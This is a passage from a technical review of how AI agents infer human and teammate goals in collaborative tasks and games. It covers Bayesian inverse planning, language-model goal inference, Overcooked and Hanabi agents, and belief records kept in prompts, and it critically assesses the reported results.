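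Using actions alone scored poorly partly because every assistant in the main experiment stopped updating its beliefs once the person had made her request. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the assistants keep watching, the relative plan length for actions alone fell from 1.68 to 1.15 in the gem puzzles and from 1.30 to 1.03 in the home. CLIPS itself scored 0.99 and 1.12, though the second figure includes one problem in which the robot and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress. An assistant that keeps watching can therefore make up for most of what it missed by ignoring the words.

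Instructions mainly help the model infer the goal sooner. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had already found this in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, using a precursor of CLIPS that watches a human-robot team without helping. It used GPT-3 to score the instructions. Before anyone had moved, it gave the true goal an average probability of 64% with an instruction and 25% without one, which is chance with four possible gems. By the end, the figures were 99% and 98%. With instructions, its judgements had a correlation of 0.965 with those of human observers.

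### Could the language model do it alone?

GPT-4V's failure is weak evidence that a language model needs Bayes' rule, because CLIPS received an exact symbolic map of each puzzle while GPT-4V had to read the maze from a picture. It misread the pictures, making up labels for objects and failing to identify which gems were behind which doors. Later models have done much better at similar puzzles. GPT-4o handled most of the scenarios from Saad and colleagues when given worked examples, without a separate program to do the inference.

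*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test. Its system, LIRAS, uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to read a task's instructions and pictures and write a formal description of the environment and of what the character in it might want or believe. A separate program then does the Bayesian inference. In a comparison without the inference program, Gemini wrote the same kind of description but also answered the questions itself. Its answers matched human judgements significantly less well than the full system's did. OpenAI's o3, a much larger model that reasons before it answers, matched human judgements well on some tasks and poorly on others.

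Some of these tasks changed the rules of the key puzzles, for instance by requiring two keys for a door or making a key open only doors of a different colour. LIRAS could handle these changes because it writes a new description for each set of rules, whereas people had written the rules for CLIPS by hand. So there is decent evidence that handing the calculation to a separate program helped the models of early 2025. Newer models may need it less. The evaluation also measured agreement with human observers and did not require a robot to help anyone.

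### Predicting behaviour with the language model

Computing $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})$ with a planner can take too long because it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model for this step too.

The task comes from the board game La Boca. A person and a robot take turns stacking nine coloured pieces inside a space four cells wide, deep and high. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures. For each picture the person might have, one call to the language model predicts what the person would do, and another scores how well the predictions match what the person has done. These scores replace the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The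 language model then plans with the resulting probabilities, and an ordinary program rejects physically impossible placements.

Five graduate students each built with three robots: the full system, the same system without the estimate of the person's goal, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They averaged 5.2 steps with the full system, 6.4 without the estimate and 10.2 with the trained agent. Four of the five gave up on the trained agent in frustration, so the 10.2 isn't a completion time. The average score on a trust questionnaire was 68.6 before the experiment. It rose to 84.9 after the full system and 81.1 after the version without the estimate, and fell to 57.1 after the trained agent.

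Only the comparison between the first two robots tests goal inference, since they differ in nothing else. A gap of 1.2 steps among five people is weak evidence. The robot also updated its estimate only twice in a typical game, though the true picture became more probable each time.

The trained agent seems to have failed because agents trained with copies of themselves often coordinate poorly with other partners. In simulation, two trained agents finished all ten of their games, in five steps on average, and two language-model players finished six out of ten, but a trained agent paired with a language-model player finished none.

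Using a language model as the predictor saves computation, but its scores are not guaranteed to behave like probabilities. Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibrating them to future work. Goel and colleagues' agent, BayesBeliefAgent, instead scores a partner's moves without a language model.

### People who don't plan efficiently

Inverse planning infers a goal from behaviour by assuming that people act more or less efficiently, so inefficient behaviour can mislead it. In the 2023 study of outside observers, Ying and colleagues noticed that the inferences could go wrong if the person stood idle for a few extra steps. People also have preferences about who does the work. If someone asks the robot to fetch a key that is closer to her than to it, she may just not feel like walking, but a robot that expects an efficient division of labour may infer from the request that she wants a different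 gem.

CLIPS deals with this in the gem puzzles by considering four possibilities for how burdensome each kind of work is for the person and the robot. Even so, it inferred the wrong goal in one of the 30 puzzles, because the person's moves made little sense for the gem she wanted, and then confidently did the wrong thing. The version that picks a goal at random sometimes helped her by luck.

One failure in 30 is a good record, but failures would probably be more common with real people. The simulated person in these tests generally followed an efficient joint plan after making her request, which matches how CLIPS models people.

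### When the true goal is not on the list

Every system so far compares candidates from a list: four gems, up to 12 household tasks, or four pictures (three that participants might receive and one decoy). CLIPS goes through every goal, and every command that a request might express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are too many goals or commands. Two other methods that combine language models with inverse planning, BIP-ALM and LIMP, also restrict the possible goals. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that they assume people's goals are about where household objects should go.

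If the true goal isn't among the candidates, the formula still produces an answer, which can look just as certain. Suppose the woman in the book-and-coat example really wants a blanket, which the robot hasn't considered. Neither candidate explains her behaviour well, so the likelihoods of her actions might be 0.08 for the book and 0.02 for the coat, and those of her request 0.06 and 0.03. Each likelihood is a tenth of what it was, but the ratios are the same, so the probability of the book is still 8/9 and the robot still goes to fetch it. Waiting for more evidence may not help, because it can push the probability of the least bad candidate towards 1.

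Robotics researchers ran into this problem before language models came into use. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Dragan and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot can't represent that wish, so it explains the push with something it can represent and learns a preference she doesn't have. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because the robot is only uncertain about which of its candidate explanations is right.

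The scaling step removes the total score, which is a useful clue to how well the candidates explain what a person does. Before scaling, the scores for the book and the coat added up to 0.27 in the original example but only 0.0027 here. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot should estimate how well its candidates explain a person's actions, and learn less when they explain them badly. Dragan and colleagues had earlier tested a similar rule with people who physically corrected a robot arm, and it reduced unintended learning.

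### Letting the list grow

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, a method first presented in 2024 that learns what someone wants through conversation, adding new candidate goals as it proceeds. For each candidate, such as "I want cocoa" or "I want noodles", a language model plays a person who has that goal, and GOOD calculates how likely that person would be to say what the user actually said. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more likely to come from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

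GOOD can also detect when the user's goal may be missing from its list of candidates. One candidate, the "Unspecified Goal", has the model play a person without giving it any particular goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", this candidate may explain the words better than either cocoa or noodles does. When that happens, GOOD prompts a language model for new goals. It also drops candidates that have stayed unlikely.

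Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten simulated shoppers and on five simulated people who wanted help at home. They compared it with two simpler versions. The first kept a list of goals but had a language model pick the likeliest one directly, and GOOD beat it in both settings. The second kept no list and chose actions from the conversation so far. GOOD beat it at shopping when a language model judged the results, but human judges saw no significant difference. In the household tests, neither the language model nor the human judges saw a significant difference. So Bayes' rule was a better way to choose from a list of goals, but the evidence that keeping a list helped was weak.

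*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), the same team's follow-up to this study, replaced the role-play with a tournament in which a language model picks the likelier of two candidate goals. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the tournament helped only when the right answer was among the candidates. When the candidates were rephrasings of the given options, which always included the right one, the tournament chose correctly every time. Asking a model outright for the likeliest candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a language model had to come up with the candidates, the tournament's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as asking outright or answering the question with no candidates at all.

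Actions can also help to fill the list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a robot cook that proposes dishes from both a person's stated preferences and the steps taken so far. A language model rates how well each dish fits, and BALI uses Bayes' rule only to choose a question to ask, so it isn't inverse planning in the strict sense. It asks when its uncertainty outweighs a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. For example, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good question if the person might be making either oatmeal or a parfait.

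Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the person was making one of 30 recipes that the robot didn't know about. The table shows how often each method ranked the right dish first or in its top three, and how many unnecessary steps the robot added. The results for BALI and the plain language model are for the smaller of the two language models tested.

| Method | First place | Top three | Extra steps |
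|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 56% | 87% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 50% | 87% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |

Without asking questions, BALI was hardly better than GOOD at naming the dish, but it wasted about a third as many steps. One likely reason is that BALI, like CLIPS, favours steps that suit several plausible goals, while GOOD, in Ghose and colleagues' setup, acted on the single most probable one. BALI also looks a few steps ahead, which may explain part of the difference.

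A list of recipes still helped. Given the 30 recipes, BALI without questions added 1.9 steps, and GOOD added 5.0. When BALI also had many worked-out ways of making each recipe and could ask questions, it added none. In all these sessions, the person stuck to one recipe and made no mistakes.

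## How do agents read teammates' intentions in cooking games?

Players in standard Overcooked-AI don't state preferences or make requests, so an agent has to judge its partner's intentions from the partner's position, what it is holding and what it has just done. ProAgent, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2023, writes this judgement in plain English before it picks a skill. Researchers were still using ProAgent as a baseline in 2026. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, includes it but leaves out the Hierarchical Language Agent, which takes commands through a chat window and plays in a different kitchen. Unlike ProAgent, which can only observe its partner, the agents in *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) can send each other messages.

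### A single decision

Besides the rules and the list of skills, ProAgent's prompt can include worked examples, each with a scene, an analysis and the right choice.

Suppose both cooks have just picked up an onion and the pot is empty. A script describes this scene in text, including the positions of the dispensers, the pot and the serving counter. The model receives this description along with the latest entries from its memory, which holds earlier scenes, analyses, guesses and skills. The memory has a fixed length, so the oldest entries drop out.

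When both players have onions and the pot has room for three, ProAgent might predict that its teammate will add an onion and decide to do the same. It should add its onion whatever the teammate does, because the soup needs both. The prediction matters when the pot already holds two onions and each player is carrying another. Only one more fits, so if the teammate is about to add its onion, ProAgent should put its own down and fetch a dish.

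If the model chooses to fill a dish with soup before there is any soup, the check rejects the action. The model then goes through the skill's preconditions one at a time to find the one that failed. When it plans again, it also makes a new guess about the teammate.

When ProAgent misjudges a teammate's intention, overwriting the wrong guess gives the model an accurate record of what the teammate did. Marking the guess as wrong instead keeps the mistake in memory, so that the model can work out why it misread the teammate. Neither method changes the model itself, so a correction lasts only as long as the entry stays in memory. ProAgent also records one guess rather than a probability for each skill, so unlike the Bayesian agents, it doesn't track its uncertainty.

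### Five trained rivals

Zhang and colleagues compared ProAgent with agents trained by five methods, which differ mainly in the partners an agent practises with. One is ordinary self-play. In population-based training (PBT), a group of agents learn together. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) uses finished self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them as practice partners. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) makes the partners diverse, and COLE keeps adding partners during training.

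Each agent played with all the others from both starting positions, with five games per pairing. The table compares ProAgent's average score with that of the highest-scoring trained agent in the same kitchen and position.

| Kitchen | ProAgent as Player 0 | Best trained agent as Player 0 | ProAgent as Player 1 | Best trained agent as Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 197.3 | 196.3 (FCP) | 194.2 | 196.0 (FCP) |
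| Asymmetric Advantages | 228.7 | 201.3 (COLE) | 229.8 | 184.0 (MEP) |
| Coordination Ring | 175.3 | 168.8 (COLE) | 183.0 | 159.3 (MEP) |
| Forced Coordination | 49.7 | 44.7 (FCP) | 31.0 | 61.7 (PBT) |
| Counter Circuit | 126.3 | 95.5 (COLE) | 128.5 | 100.8 (COLE) |

ProAgent came first in eight of the ten rows of results, and no trained method was consistently second. Its lead was convincing in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, where one soup is worth 20 points, it scored within two points of FCP either way.

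The exception is Forced Coordination, where ProAgent scored 31 as Player 1, behind PBT, COLE, MEP and (barely) FCP. Scores in this kitchen vary so much that the exact ranking means little, but the poor result is still a concern because neither cook can serve a soup alone, so understanding the partner ought to matter more here than in any other kitchen. Two copies of GPT-4-turbo averaged 180 points in it when Agashe and colleagues had them play together, so the kitchen isn't too hard for language models. The difficulty seems to lie in working with trained agents, which also scored poorly with one another.

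When paired with human proxies, ProAgent outscored the trained agents in four of the five kitchens, and on average it scored over 10% more than the best earlier method. Its lead was especially large as Player 0 in Forced Coordination. Swapping the starting positions hardly affected ProAgent's scores, whereas the trained agents did much better from the left-hand position in the asymmetric kitchens.

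### How much did the guess contribute?

The only direct evidence of how much guessing a teammate's intentions helps is the ablation in Cramped Room, where the guess added 20 points and the analysis of the scene added 84. The 20 points are hard to interpret because the full agent's score also varied with the set-up in the same kitchen. It scored 204 in the ablation but averaged 197.3 and 194.2 in the main comparison, a difference of 7 to 10 points, or up to half the apparent effect of the guess.

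The ablation also may not have isolated the effect of thinking about the teammate. In the prompt's template for worked examples, the analysis includes a sentence beginning "I guess two players will". An agent without the explicit guess may therefore still have thought about its teammate, in which case 20 points underestimates the effect. But writing down a guess also gives the model one more step of reasoning, which might have helped regardless of its content. A better control would have been a step of the same length about something other than the teammate, or a guess copied from a different game. If the score had stayed at 204 with the copied guess, the content of the guess would have contributed nothing.

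Cramped Room was also a poor choice of kitchen for the ablation. Both cooks can reach everything, so either can make up for the other's mistakes, and ProAgent had no real lead over FCP there for the ablation to explain. The same test in Forced Coordination or Counter Circuit would have been much more informative.

ProAgent scored low in a later test by Goel and colleagues, who ran it on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in a burrito-making kitchen. The newer model made little difference. But their prompt told the model to think silently and output a single action, and a simple rule supplied the description of the teammate's intent. In the original ablation, skipping the written analysis and the guess about the teammate's intent cut the score by half, so the low scores in the burrito kitchen may reflect this version of ProAgent more than the original design.

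### Why beating trained agents proves little about inference

ProAgent's wins show that it works well with unfamiliar partners, but it has advantages besides its guesses about their intentions. It starts without the rigid habits of trained agents, has a written explanation of the game, and uses a controller that can get it past a teammate or out of a deadlock. An agent with these advantages could outscore the trained agents without considering what its teammate wants.

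In other games, Agashe and colleagues had the model interpret its partner's behaviour before acting, but they left this step out of Overcooked-AI because it was slow and expensive and brought only marginal benefits. Without it, GPT-4-turbo, paired with human proxies, outscored an agent trained alongside a model of human play in nine of the ten combinations of kitchen and position. In Counter Circuit, for instance, it scored 140 and 100 from the two positions, against 69.5 and 57.6 for the other agent.

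Hidden-Utility Self-Play, a stronger trained method designed for unfamiliar human partners, beat GPT-4-turbo in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen and roughly matched it in the two other kitchens with results. GPT-4-turbo played only one game from each position, so small differences aren't meaningful.

These results show that a language model can beat some trained agents without an explicit step for inferring its partner's intentions. GPT-4-turbo may still have taken its partner into account, since its description of the kitchen included the partner's position and what the partner was holding, and it had to give a brief reason for each action.

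### Games that depend more on the partner

Agashe and colleagues first released their benchmark in 2023 and published it in 2025. Besides Overcooked-AI and Hanabi, it includes two chase games set in a maze of rooms. In Collab Capture, two agents try to trap a thief, sometimes by opening or closing doors for each other. In Collab Escape, they must repair two generators while a killer hunts them, and they win if either escapes. One agent may have to lure the killer away, or sacrifice itself, so the other can finish the repairs.

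In three of the games, they tested GPT-4-turbo with and without the step for reasoning about the partner.

| Game | With partner reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, points out of 25 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| Collab Escape, success rate | 83% | 50% |
| Collab Capture, success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Collab Capture, turns needed | 3.5 | 4.75 |

The step helped least in Collab Capture, where the agents can see everyone's position and every door. Agashe and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing games in which a good move depends mostly on the state of the environment from games in which it depends on what the partner believes or intends. Overcooked-AI is mostly the first kind, and Hanabi is mostly the second.

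This distinction is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Collab Escape had two starting situations with three trials each, so its success rates amount to five wins out of six and three out of six. Even in Hanabi, as with ProAgent, catching bad moves helped more than thinking about the partner. When Agashe and colleagues also removed the step in which the model checks its chosen move, the score fell from 10.3 to 4.3, and the agent lost all its lives in every game.

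GPT-4-turbo was a mediocre Hanabi player, but its scores depended less on its partner than those of SAD, a trained agent. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 points with a copy of itself, and 15 and 12 with two trained agents it had not played with before. SAD scored 23.7 with a copy of itself but only 11.3 and 8 with the same two agents.

### Questions about the partner

A game score mixes many abilities, so Agashe and colleagues also wrote a multiple-choice test. They picked 66 tricky moments from the four games and wrote three questions about each, making 198 in total. The first question is about the environment, such as how many more onions a pot needs. The second is about the partner's intentions or needs, and the third is about the best next action.

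In one Hanabi position, no cards have been played yet, and each colour has to start with a 1. Bob holds a red 3, a white 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a blue 4, but he can't see them. The model has to pick the hint that will get him to play a card. Telling him which cards are white would point to both the 1 and the 4, and he couldn't tell them apart. Telling him which cards are 1s points to a single card, and he can work out that any 1 is playable. To answer correctly, the model has to consider the hint from Bob's point of view.

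GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the environment. Models generally did worse on questions about partners, although GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o still did well. The top model scored below 40% on questions about the best next action, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

The model could do so well in Overcooked-AI despite its poor answers because the test consists of hard cases chosen by hand, while most moves in an actual game are routine and a bad one usually wastes only a few steps. The gap between the second and third questions is more interesting, since knowing what a partner intends is evidently not enough to work out how to help.

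Agashe and colleagues also compared the test results with game scores. Models that understood the environment better did better at Overcooked-AI, but performance on the partner questions was less closely linked to game scores. In Hanabi, both links were strong. The comparison covers only four models, so one unusual model could change these results.

Newer models are better at Hanabi, but *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models and concludes that they are not yet all-round players. Part of the problem is memory. Models including o3 and Grok-3 did worse, by 2.7 on average, when they had to track the game from their own earlier turns instead of being given the deductions. A low score can therefore come from forgetting a hint as well as from misunderstanding why the partner gave it.

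### More than one recipe

In some newer tests, the agent also doesn't know what its partner is cooking. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a version of Counter Circuit with tomatoes and three recipes. The cooks can't see each other when they are on opposite sides of the ring, so each has to infer the recipe from what is in the pot and which dispenser the other visits.

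The kitchen with three salads that Biswas and colleagues used for NestRL creates a similar problem. They tested ProAgent in it with a current model, GPT-6.1. The model received a text map of the kitchen, the recipes, and a list of the objects within reach. It wrote an analysis, predicted its partner's intention, and chose from seven skills, such as chopping, putting an ingredient on the plate, or waiting. An ordinary program handled the movement. Without it, the models that Biswas and colleagues tried often failed at subtasks that one cook can do alone.

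ProAgent played ten rounds with each partner. Each round had five short games, and after each game ProAgent received a summary of what both cooks had picked up, chopped and delivered, and when. It started each round with no memory of earlier ones. A game counted as a success if the pair delivered a salad within the time limit.

ProAgent succeeded every time with partners who always made the same salad. Inferring the goal is simple in this case because the partner's first ingredient reveals the recipe, and the partner never switches to another.

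The next partners could make all three salads and adapted to the other cook. They had trained with cooks who each made only one kind of salad, so they tended to wait, see what the other cook started and join in. ProAgent succeeded in 89% of games with them, compared with 82% for NestRL, which had trained with similar partners. How ProAgent compared with five other learning methods again depended heavily on their training partners. Those methods succeeded in 35% to 56% of games when they had trained only with cooks who never adapted. When they had trained with adaptive partners instead, they succeeded in 68% to 92%, and the best two were statistically indistinguishable from ProAgent.

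An 89% success rate with these partners also requires little insight into them. ProAgent could pick any salad and let the partner follow.

That strategy fails if the partner can't make the chosen salad. Biswas and colleagues tested this in a larger kitchen with six salads, grouped into three pairs. Each partner could make only one pair, and the other cook had to find out which. ProAgent's success rate fell to 33%, compared with 77% for NestRL. The other five methods, trained only with cooks who never adapted, scored between 28% and 41%.

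ProAgent learned during a round, with its success rate rising from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth. By the fifth game it had four summaries showing which ingredients its partner had and hadn't touched, yet it still failed more than half the time. The results don't show whether GPT-6.1 misunderstood what its partner could make or understood but chose badly. There was also no version of ProAgent that skipped predicting the partner's intention, so we don't know how much that step contributes with a modern model.

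Biswas and colleagues attribute NestRL's success to probing, in which it picks up an ingredient, holds it and watches how the partner reacts. Partners responded after a median of 12 steps when they could use the ingredient and 29 when they couldn't. But probing rarely led to success when NestRL started with an unsuitable ingredient. It switched to a suitable one 61% of the time, and only 21% of the games where it switched succeeded, so it recovered in about 13% of the games that started this way.

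Choosing a first ingredient that suited its partner, which NestRL did in 87% of games, helped more. A cook who guesses at random among the three pairs in the first game, then remembers the answer for the other four, would be right $(1/3 + 4)/5 \approx 87\%$ of the time. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that NestRL mostly learns what its partner can make once and uses that knowledge in later games.

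NestRL had one advantage in this comparison, because it had trained with 30 partners of the same three types, while GPT-6.1 had to discover from play that its partners had limits.

### Cooks written as code

The best recent results in games of this kind come from language models that write a program to play the game instead of making decisions during it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the rules of a game and two hours to write the program. Each model could test its program only with copies of itself. Chirra and colleagues then paired programs from separate runs, which had never played together.

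Overcooked V2, one of the games, includes kitchens where the cooks have to settle on a convention while playing. In the larger of these, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 231 points when paired with copies of themselves and 218 when paired with programs from other runs. The best of four trained methods averaged 23 with partners from other training runs. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

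Some of the programs predict how the partner will respond, signal which convention they are following, and switch conventions if the partner does something else. Anyone can inspect the code that interprets the partner's behavior, but Chirra and colleagues didn't remove it to see how much it contributed. They acknowledge that programs written by similar models may also work well together because the models make similar assumptions.

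In Hanabi, the programs scored up to 21.9 when paired with copies of themselves, well above GPT-4-turbo's 13.3 but below the 24 or more of trained agents. When paired with bots trained on human games, the programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 19.3, about the same as the best conventionally trained agent. Chirra and colleagues got better results by combining the two approaches. They had a model write a program that follows conventions used by human players, then trained a neural network through self-play while encouraging it to copy the program's moves. The resulting agents scored over 24 with copies of themselves and up to 21.8 with the bots trained on human games.

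## What should a prompt ask an agent to record about its partner?

Between one call and the next, a language model keeps only what the next prompt contains. Many agents therefore write a record and update it as they go, and whoever designs the prompt has to decide what belongs in it. Suppose an agent and its partner are putting away groceries in a home where they can't always see each other. Three kinds of record might look like this (the entries are invented):

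- Facts about the world: "The milk is in the refrigerator. Two bags are on the kitchen table. My partner is in the hall, holding the bread."
- Hypotheses about the partner's strategy: "My partner puts cold food away first and leaves the tins to me, so she'll probably take the yoghurt next. This guess has been right three times and wrong once."
- The partner's likely beliefs: "My partner left the kitchen before I moved the milk, so she probably thinks it's still on the table."

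The record of facts includes where the partner is and what she is holding, but nothing else about her. An agent could keep this record perfectly without any idea of what she wants or knows.

### Facts about the world

Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, had teams of three agents defuse five bombs in a text game with five rooms. Defusing a bomb takes one, two or three cuts in the right colour order. Each agent carries cutters for only two of the three colours, so agents sometimes need each other's help. Each round, an agent can move to an adjoining room, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and can also message the others. It sees only its own room and its teammates' locations. A team has 30 rounds to score up to 90 points.

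The agents' memory held the rules and the last two rounds. An agent that inspected a bomb in round 3 had therefore lost the bomb's colours by round 6, unless someone had mentioned them again. In one condition, the agents also kept a written record, which Li and colleagues call a belief state. It listed the contents of the current room, the teammates' locations, the connections between rooms, everything known about each bomb, each agent's cutters and the available actions. It had no field for what a teammate knew, believed or intended.

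| Team | Score | Rounds needed | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 30.0 (time ran out) | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with the record | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Trained agents | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | – |

The trained agents had practised for 45 million steps, and the planner controlled all three players with perfect information. Each condition had only three trials. The two GPT-4 conditions had standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 rounds, so the gap of 16 rounds between them is very unlikely to be luck. But we can't tell from three trials how large the gap would be in other buildings.

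After each action, Li and colleagues also asked the agent about the action's consequences, and human annotators marked the answers. With the record, GPT-4 did better on questions about its own knowledge (97.2% correct, up from 80.0%) and on first-order questions about what a teammate knew (80.1%, up from 60.0%). Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 69.4% on second-order questions, which asked whether a teammate realised what the agent knew.

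The gains on first-order theory-of-mind questions are evidence of better memory, not of modelling the partner, because the record contained nothing about teammates' minds. Whether Charlie knows what is in Room 5 depends on whether Charlie has been there or has heard about it, so an agent that keeps better track of rooms, bombs and positions should answer correctly more often. The two teams also faced different questions, and a team that finishes in 12 rounds has less history to forget than one that takes 28. Li and colleagues leave adding teammates' knowledge to the record for future work.

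One incident suggests how that addition might help. An agent called Alpha told its team that it was moving to Room 8, but the move failed because Alpha couldn't reach the room from where it was. Li and colleagues then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. In fact, Alpha did not know. Charlie might have believed the message, but could also see Alpha's location and work out that the move had failed. An agent with the written record answered that Charlie might assume Alpha would eventually learn what was in the room, and missed the fact that Alpha had never arrived. The record included Alpha's location but not what Alpha had told the others, so nothing prompted the agent to compare the two.

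Recording facts helps even when an agent has no partner. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tests single agents on household and science tasks. A record of what the agent had already seen helped in some settings, and adding the possible locations of unseen objects consistently helped more.

Written records can also hurt performance. In *ABBEL* (2025), agents that relied on their own written beliefs often did worse than agents that could read the whole history, because an omission or mistake carried over into every later turn. This was less of a risk for Li and colleagues' agents, which would have forgotten the history anyway. A current model could easily hold a whole bomb game in its prompt, so the record might save fewer rounds today. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed two models' scratchpads and found that the effect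 depended on the model, and that the scratchpad helped when agents used it for planning.

### Hypotheses about the partner's strategy

ProAgent guesses its teammate's next skill. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that instead records guesses about how another player behaves in general, and keeps score of how well each guess predicts. In their cooking game, the agent goes through these steps whenever the pair delivers a dish:

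1. A program notes what the teammate has done, such as picking up a tomato.
2. The language model judges whether each hypothesis on record predicted this.
3. Unless a hypothesis has already proved reliable, the model writes a new one. It can see the best earlier hypotheses, so it can refine one of them instead of starting again.
4. The model uses the reliable hypothesis to predict what the teammate will do next. If there isn't one, it makes a separate prediction from the newest hypothesis and each of the five best earlier ones.
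5. The model chooses a strategy to suit the teammate, and other parts of the agent turn it into moves.

Each hypothesis has a value $V$ that starts at 0. After a prediction, the agent updates it with

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent treats a hypothesis as reliable once $V$ reaches 0.7. An unbroken run of correct predictions takes $V$ to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, so a new hypothesis needs at least four. A single miss brings even a perfect value of 1 down to 0.4, and the agent starts looking for alternatives again. This lets it notice quickly when a partner changes strategy. The disadvantage in the cooking game is that predictions are tested only after deliveries, so the agent plays the first few dishes on an unproven guess.

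The kitchen has two separate sides. One is better placed for delivering soup and the other for fetching tomatoes, so the cooks do best by specialising, although either can make soup alone. The partner was a skilled cook, a less trained version of that cook, or a cook that never moved.

Cross and colleagues compared their agent with three simpler ones, all using GPT-4. ReAct reasons briefly and then acts. Reflexion adds a step that reviews whether the last plan worked. PlanReAct writes a high-level plan first but has no such review. The table shows average rewards over five episodes, with standard errors.

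| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628 ± 35 | 403 ± 70 | 293 ± 38 | 225 ± 60 |
| Semi-skilled | 499 ± 78 | 456 ± 56 | 403 ± 65 | 254 ± 39 |
| Motionless | 427 ± 43 | 293 ± 37 | 398 ± 34 | 384 ± 21 |

Cross and colleagues' agent did significantly better than the others with the skilled partner. They write that this was true whenever the partner was functional, but with the semi-skilled partner their agent led PlanReAct by 43 points, less than half the standard error of that difference. With the motionless partner, Reflexion came within 29 points of their agent without recording any hypotheses.

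PlanReAct is the closest thing to an ablation in a cooperative game. According to Cross and colleagues, it differs from Hypothetical Minds only in lacking the module that models other players. In the cooking game, however, they also gave Hypothetical Minds Reflexion's review step, to stop it from repeating plans that had no effect, such as trying to pick up a tomato while holding a dish. Reflexion outscored ReAct by 67 points with the skilled partner and 149 with the semi-skilled one, which roughly indicates how much that step helps. If it helped PlanReAct as much, Hypothetical Minds' lead over PlanReAct would fall from 225 points to about 158 with the skilled partner and disappear with the semi-skilled one. These estimates are rough because the errors are large, but they suggest that modelling the partner helped when the partner was skilled enough to be worth coordinating with.

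Cross and colleagues tested the module's parts separately only in a competitive game, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect resources before they duel. Scoring and refining hypotheses both helped there. Keeping earlier hypotheses helped too, but keeping more than three added little. Prediction matters far more in this game than in cooking, though, because a player can't win consistently without predicting its opponent. Nobody has shown that scoring hypotheses helps in cooking games.

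### The other players' likely beliefs

Guandan is a Chinese card game for two teams of two. Each player starts with 27 cards, partners can't see each other's hands or talk, and everyone tries to get rid of their cards first. A team gets 4 points if its players finish first and second, 2 if they finish first and third, and 1 if they finish first and last. The other team loses the same number of points.

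Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared three prompts in *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*. The plain prompt has the agent plan from the rules, its cards and the history of play. The first-order prompt also has it write down what the other three players probably believe and what their hands may lack. The second-order prompt adds what the other players may believe about the agent's hand and plans. Each team played 40 games against each of three opponents: random players, players following simple rules, and DanZero+, a strong trained system. The table shows average points per game across the three opponents.

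| Model | Plain | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.26 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo without a shortlist | −2.13 | −1.59 | −1.59 |

Most of GPT-4-turbo's improvement came against DanZero+. Its average there was −2.97 with the plain prompt, −3.14 with the first-order prompt and −0.88 with the second-order prompt. Yim and colleagues describe the second-order result as comparable to the trained system, although GPT-4-turbo still lost on average. Baichuan2-13B did worse with either belief prompt than with the plain one.

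In all rows but the last, a separate trained model gave the agent a shortlist of five good moves. With the plain prompt, the shortlist raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 2.81 points, whereas writing down beliefs added at most 0.54. A player in Guandan may have dozens of legal moves, and the models almost always chose one of the first few on the list.

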